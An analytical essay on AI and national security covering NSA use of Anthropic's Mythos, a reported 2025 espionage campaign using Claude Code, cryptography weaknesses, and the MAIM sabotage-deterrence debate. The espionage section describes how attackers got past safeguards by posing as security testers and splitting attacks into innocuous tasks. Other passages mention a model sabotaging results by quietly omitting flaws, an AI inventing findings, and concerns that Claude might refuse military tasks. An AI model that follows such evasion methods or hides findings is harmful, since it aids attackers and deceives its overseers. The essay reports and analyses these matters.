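The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret networks. On April 19, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. One source said its use was also spreading elsewhere in the Pentagon. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the Axios report.

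It was unclear what the NSA did with the model. Other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems. Amodei held talks with senior officials two days before Axios' report, and Axios' sources expected the next steps to concern use by departments other than the Pentagon.

If the report is right, it badly weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. The NSA would be an especially valuable target for a hostile supplier. Its staff can check the flaws that a model reports but can't easily detect the ones it omits, so a sabotaged model could leave out a few that the supplier could exploit. Officials who took that risk seriously should have kept Mythos away from this work above all.

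The argument that won in court was that Claude might refuse a task when the military needs it. That argument holds up better, because a refusal may delay someone looking for software flaws by only an afternoon.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers used Anthropic's models for espionage before Mythos existed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

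The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They claimed to work for security companies testing defences and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to a break-in and the choice of which data to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second, but did not explain how it had counted the work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was 3 or 4 percent. But the person made the most important decisions in those minutes, and someone had also built the system that directed Claude. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much skill the attackers needed.

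Claude also made the attackers' work harder because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

Anthropic said it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it published no evidence that outsiders could test. China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The denial is weak evidence that China was not involved, because the ministry would probably deny a real operation too.

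Several security experts were unconvinced. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the digital traces attackers leave behind. Beaumont's objection is the best one, because such traces would have let other organisations check their networks and outsiders test Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

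Other critics doubted the technology itself. DeepLearning.AI's *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help and added little to decades-old hacking tools. Five months later, Mythos Preview seriously weakened that objection by completing a 32-step attack by itself. But a stronger model's success in 2026 doesn't prove what Claude did in 2025, and the complaints about missing evidence still apply. Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, argued that even if AI hacking was still poor, defenders would be foolish to assume it would stay that way.

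Chip controls could not have prevented this campaign, because the attackers used a model running on an American company's computers. Anthropic could stop them because it could see what its customers were doing, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would not have seen the attackers' activity.

### Encryption and the reported request to pause

Developers can patch most software flaws, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to repair. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any useful time. If somebody finds a shortcut, everyone has to switch to a method based on a different problem. Governments were already planning a switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

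In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards.

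*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the discussions had begun in the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that officials did not see "an immediate and widespread threat".

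The next day, the New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine later work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. It was unclear whether every company complied.

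The NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their statement, the companies neither confirmed nor denied a request. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and withheld their methods, but they announced no pause. Officials probably asked for some restraint, but how much they asked for is still disputed.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objected to any slowdown. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to react. But she argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research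 would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest Fortune disclosed with the article.)

The two companies' separate discoveries support her, because a third laboratory can probably find what two have found independently. The officials' fear of theft is still reasonable, since a Chinese developer months behind could catch up at once by stealing a finished result. Confining the work to a small team would reduce that risk while keeping the warning that research provides. This would be better than a complete pause, provided the NSA did not also control publication, since a codebreaking agency has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret.

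Either way, defenders need years:

| Who | Target for moving to post-quantum methods |
|---|---|
| New US national security purchases | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |

The new encryption standards may also need replacing one day, so government guidance stresses systems whose encryption is easy to swap. On November 30, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the standards, although Goldwasser points out that the attack would take quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions". Switching to the new standards also cannot protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded and may decrypt later.

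### Whether AI favours attack or defence

For the next few years, AI is more likely to benefit attackers than defenders, although Anthropic hopes Project Glasswing will help give defenders "a durable advantage". This is because AI has made finding software flaws much faster than repairing them. Somebody has to confirm each flaw and write and test a patch, and then every user has to install it. Publishing a patch can even put users who delay at greater risk, since attackers can study it to find the flaw.

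A limited release helps if it gives defenders time to finish these repairs before attackers have a comparable model. Roughly:

time exposed = repair time − defenders' head start

The head start over other American developers was about three weeks, the time between the Mythos announcement and AISI's results for GPT-5.5. Over Chinese developers it was longer: if the tests were comparable, Kimi K3 in July had still not caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview. Suppose the head start is four months. The repair times here are assumptions for illustration:

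| System | Repair time (months) | Time exposed (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 1 | 0 |
| Company server | 6 | 2 |
| Factory or hospital equipment | 60 | 56 |

Doubling the head start to eight months would protect the server completely but hardly help the factory. Old equipment that nobody can patch needs to be replaced or isolated from the internet, however long a developer holds back its model.

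The long-term outlook is better for defenders, who can search their own code before releasing it and protect every user with a single fix. AISI found that bigger budgets bring better results. The analyst Drew Breunig concludes from this, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), that to secure a system, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. Linux users can share that cost, while rival intelligence services are unlikely to pool their spending.

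This works only if flaws eventually run low, but AI also quickly writes new code with new flaws. A town water company that runs its own ageing software has nobody to share the cost with. AI will probably end up favouring defenders of popular, well-funded software and attackers of neglected systems, which include a good deal of infrastructure that matters in war.

Governments have mixed motives for fixing software flaws, because the fixes also protect their rivals. A patch for Linux protects Chinese ministries as well as American banks, and it may close a flaw that the NSA was using. Exploits are valuable only while they stay secret, so an intelligence agency with early access to a model like Mythos has some reason to report fewer flaws than it finds.

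### Access for allies and rivals

All of Glasswing's launch partners were American. Allied countries benefit when those partners fix common software, but no partner will search a foreign government's tax system or military networks for vulnerabilities. British agencies had an advantage because they could use Mythos through AISI. The United States would itself benefit from offering other close allies the same access, since a break-in at an allied ministry can expose American secrets.

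Every additional user adds to the risk of a leak, as the contractor incident showed. But a leak does less harm as rivals' own models improve, so it makes sense to start with a small group and widen access over time, much as Anthropic did between April and October. Allies may still worry about who decides. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An ally that relies on American models for its cyber defence therefore depends partly on decisions that Washington makes in secret.

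Withholding models from China is worthwhile but gains only limited time. Chinese users can get access under false identities, as the 2025 attackers apparently did, or use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of extracting abilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing rejected the accusation.

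Developers can also catch up on their own. AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were six to ten months behind. It warned, however, that this did not show whether they would match the jump made by Mythos Preview. A government deciding how long to support restrictions on a new model could start from how long it takes to repair the systems it most wants to protect, although no realistic delay will be long enough for power stations and old military equipment.

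## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Chip controls and restricted releases can delay a rival's AI projects, but they do not give its government a reason to stop. The threat of sabotage might give it one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by being ready to sabotage any project that comes close to it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

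*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that powerful states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it, and recommends that governments make the resulting standoff more stable. One can accept the prediction but reject the recommendation.

### How MAIM would work

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. It runs like this:

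1. One country gets far ahead of its rivals in building superintelligence.
2. The rivals are in danger whatever happens next. If the leader keeps control of the system, it could use it to invent weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps even ones that defeat nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, the system might threaten everyone.
3. The leader cannot reassure them, because nobody could hold so powerful a country to its promises.
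4. The rivals therefore prepare to disable the project before it is finished.
5. The leader foresees this and holds back.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

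A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would first spy on it to find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performs badly and nobody knows why. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply, would come next. Missile strikes on data centres would be the last resort among direct attacks, although a desperate state could also threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have a chance to back down after each step.

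For the standoff to be stable, each government must know roughly what the other will not tolerate. It must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots, at first through spying and later perhaps through inspections. Its own projects must also stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise against fortifying data centres in ways that a rival could see as preparation for a breakout, and want them built far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for agreeing to remain vulnerable in 1972, when they signed a treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles.

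MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, who have no data centres to threaten. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against uses such as making bioweapons. American chip controls already do some of this, though their main target is China. The third, competitiveness, involves using AI widely in the economy and the armed forces, and making chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

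The parts of the strategy can conflict. Security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model also keeps out a rival's spies, but MAIM relies on spying for rivals to monitor each other's AI work. And if Washington pursues competitiveness energetically, Beijing may have trouble distinguishing that from a bid for dominance.

### When sabotage would be worth the risk

A government should sabotage a project only if the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the costs it expects to incur:

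q·H > C + r·E

- **q** is the chance that the sabotage succeeds.
- **H** is the harm it averts if it does.
- **C** is the direct cost of the operation.
- **r** is the chance that the rival escalates in response.
- **E** is the cost of that escalation.

Suppose a government considers a cyberattack on the single data centre where its rival is training a dangerous model. In arbitrary units, a successful attack would avert 100 of harm, the operation would cost 2, and escalation would do 300 of harm. The attack has a 40 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of causing escalation. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40, and the expected loss is 2 + 0.05 × 300 = 17, so the government attacks. It would attack at any chance of success above 17 percent.

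The rival can reduce q by dispersing the project. If either of two data centres could finish the training, the attacker has to disable both. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, q drops to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, just below the threshold. If both sites run the same flawed software, however, one exploit may work on both, and dispersal helps much less. Hiding the project also reduces q, to about 13 percent if the attacker has only a one-in-three chance of having found the right site.

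| Option | q | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on one known site | 0.40 | 40 | 17 | Attack |
| Cyberattack on two sites | 0.16 | 16 | 17 | Hold back |
| Cyberattack on one site that may be the wrong one | 0.13 | 13 | 17 | Hold back |
| Missile strike on one known site | 0.80 | 80 | 100 | Hold back |
| The same strike if H is 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 100 | Attack |

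The missile rows assume a direct cost of 10 and a 30 percent chance of escalation. They illustrate the warning in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence will depend on the threat of missiles alone if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage. A moderately worried government would then do nothing, while a terrified one might start a war. Better cyber defence could therefore make this kind of standoff more dangerous, although it is desirable for almost every other reason.

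The attacker can also change the result. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states can increase both visibility and their capacity for sabotage to keep the standoff stable. AI models that are good at finding software flaws may raise q for attackers at first, then lower it as defenders repair their systems.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare MAIM with MAD themselves, and critics have used the comparison against them.

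| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch | Large data centres are visible, but better algorithms and hidden projects may not be |
| Second strike | Submarines survive an attack and can retaliate | A state has to act before its rival finishes, because afterwards may be too late |
| Clear threshold | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI research becomes more autonomous by degrees |
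| Speed | Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a launch | A recursion might take days or years |

The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is that MAIM has no second strike. Under MAD, a government that suspects an attack can wait, because enough of its weapons will survive for it to retaliate. RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic. MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

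*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In its nuclear model, a state attacks first only if the prize for winning is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from a nuclear war if the strike fails, and I is the cost of acting. If π is 0.9, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than about 122 to justify a strike. If D doubles, the threshold rises to about 233. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence, D has no effect on the threshold, because a country that stops does not make disaster less likely when its rival carries on, and the loser cannot hit back.

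This result assumes that the winner dominates completely. If James Fearon is right that a well-prepared country could protect its nuclear weapons even from a rival with a large AI lead, the loser would keep its second-strike capability. That would make the race less dangerous, but it would also undermine the case for MAIM, since rivals would have less reason to risk a war to stop the leader.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and doubt that MAIM shares any of them to the same degree. Besides the differences above, they point out that it may be hard to tell who carried out an AI-enabled attack, and that AI systems, unlike missiles, might escape their owners' control.

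Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such lists are based on the wrong standard for MAIM. MAIM works by pre-emption instead of retaliation, so it needs no second strike, and fear of sabotage can deter a country even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

They are right about attribution, but the comparison with Iran leaves out the hardest problem, nuclear retaliation, which Iran could not threaten. China's history is more relevant. American officials seriously considered attacking its nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and decided against it even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, as it could today.

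### Red lines that nobody can see

Deterrence requires a country to know what it must not do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the most advanced AI development, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a country must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor whether it does, and both must understand the line.

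Abecassis doubts that an intelligence recursion meets these conditions. It comes so late that a rival might have only days or weeks to react. Developers could also approach it gradually, handing over a little more of their research to AI each month, so that no single step would seem worth a war. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is difficult too. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do.

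Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AI systems designing their successors is a reasonably clear red line, and that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but it has not defined "devastating", and nobody has taken down its power grid.

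The power grid example only partly supports the case for deterrence by threat of sabotage. Everyone would recognise a national blackout as a serious attack, even if they disagreed about the exact threshold. There is no similarly recognisable moment when a developer's AI goes from doing 80 percent of the research one month to 85 percent the next.

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see who crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold sets out four problems in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

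- Chips and data centres are visible, but a country could also get ahead through better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in 2025.
- A breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories, each with several sites, are hard to watch at once.
- Spying for reassurance looks the same as spying to steal, and may itself cause a crisis.

Misjudging China's AI progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might think it was racing to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a new kind of model, and China could win before anyone reacted. Even counting the chips is hard, and outside estimates of how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China differ by hundreds of thousands. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they also have to work out what the chips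 are used for.

Defenders of the strategy answer that verification can help. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if the other side already believes the threat. Governments have sometimes got around this kind of problem by starting with crude information. The first nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites, which could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Satellites can also count large data centres, so a limit on the number or size of these centres would be much easier to start with than a limit on autonomous research.

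### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Sabotage is also more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if hackers spoil a run. Chips are difficult to destroy all at once if they are in several places, come from different makers and have different operators. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

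H is lower in the inequality if sabotage only delays the rival. If the cyberattack in the example would set the rival back six months, and that delay is worth 20 units instead of 100, the expected benefit falls from 40 to 8, below the cost of 17. The attacker might also have to repeat the attack every six months, risking escalation each time.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. To make stopping the better choice, the rival would have to threaten something worse than losing the programme, which means moving from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment.

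Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone completely. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose less alarming ways of developing AI. If it fortifies everything and refuses to talk, its rivals will at least know what it intends. These benefits are real, and in a close race a six-month delay could matter a great deal. But slowing a rival achieves much less than the stalemate that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

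### The incentive to strike early

If a rival's project may soon become unstoppable, each month of waiting reduces the chance that sabotage will work and gives the rival time to prepare its own attack. Arnold describes the resulting spiral, in which each government expects to be attacked if it seems close to success and so is tempted to strike first. Mazarr quotes the RAND researchers, who feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

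Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM only makes it easier to manage. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer an early war to permanent inferiority, regardless of what theorists write. An agreed ladder of responses would let governments signal alarm with a minor cyberattack before considering missile strikes.

This is a fair answer to critics who blame the theory for the rivalry. But the recommendations could add risks. A government that follows them will prepare attacks on its rival's data centres in peacetime, and the rival's security services may discover those preparations and assume the worst. Code meant only to slow one training run could also spread to a hospital, or the victim could mistake the attack for the start of a war. And as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the United States could try to deter sabotage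 by threatening massive retaliation.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examined what might drive states to preventive war over AI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. An attack by a country that already has advanced AI and wants to keep its monopoly appears more likely than an attack by a country trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. MAIM focuses mostly on the second case, in which the country that is behind attacks.

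### Estimates and alternatives

Delaney later tried to put numbers on the prediction. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, he divides it into three steps, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
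| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The estimates are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points would change the result to 39 percent, while lowering each by ten would change it to 15 percent.

The 70 percent may be too high for now, because a government that expects a long contest has little reason to bomb a data centre. Delaney acknowledges that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it.

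Most of the alternatives are meant to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr suggests a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals include the protection that MAIM treats as provocative.

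Which approach is better depends mainly on how suddenly advanced AI brings military power. If that power comes gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, a country that falls behind has time to adapt, and resilience is the safer choice. If AI that repeatedly improves itself could produce a decisive lead within months, protecting one country's data centre well would still leave its rival defenceless.

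Abecassis takes a third approach and moves the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor those far more easily, but such an early red line would mean giving up or postponing many of AI's benefits. It would also require both countries to fear AI itself as well as each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds some support for this approach in game theory. Including shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control in his model could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

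### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have not publicly adopted MAIM or any limit on AI development. They have made a few modest commitments about human control and communication, and only some of these are in writing.

| Meeting | Commitment | Form | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written summaries | Published doctrine, but not command systems |
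| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | American announcement | Whether officials meet and answer |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Mostly officials' remarks | Nothing specific so far |

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow and not legally binding, but both governments published it in similar words. Neither can verify the other's compliance, because no country will let a rival inspect the systems that launch its nuclear weapons. The commitment probably requires little change from either side, since leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision for themselves. It also allows AI to provide the warnings and recommendations on which a president would act.

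Talks under Trump were less productive at first. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year but signed nothing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up the channel during Xi's visit to Washington in September, and Axios described a wider dialogue on AI. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

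A government can easily test a communication channel by checking whether the other side answers. The record is not encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Even when a channel works, a government cannot use it to verify what the other side reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

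Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the account he gave to the broadcaster CNBC. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

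That would go well beyond Lima, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted by Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent may have described a real understanding that neither side wanted to write down, or he may have presented a general remark as a military promise.

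Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The word "major" could exclude a swarm of small drones, and the word "involved" could describe an officer who approves a list of targets prepared by software. The American strikes on Iran would meet that standard. An inspector examining a drone could not easily tell whether a person had to approve its attacks, because a software update could remove the requirement overnight.

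The incident channel is the closest of these commitments to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend. If a training run failed and its owners suspected foreign hackers, officials could use the channel to ask the other government about it before retaliating. A denial would prove little, but the call could give engineers a few days to check for an ordinary fault, such as a broken cooling pump.
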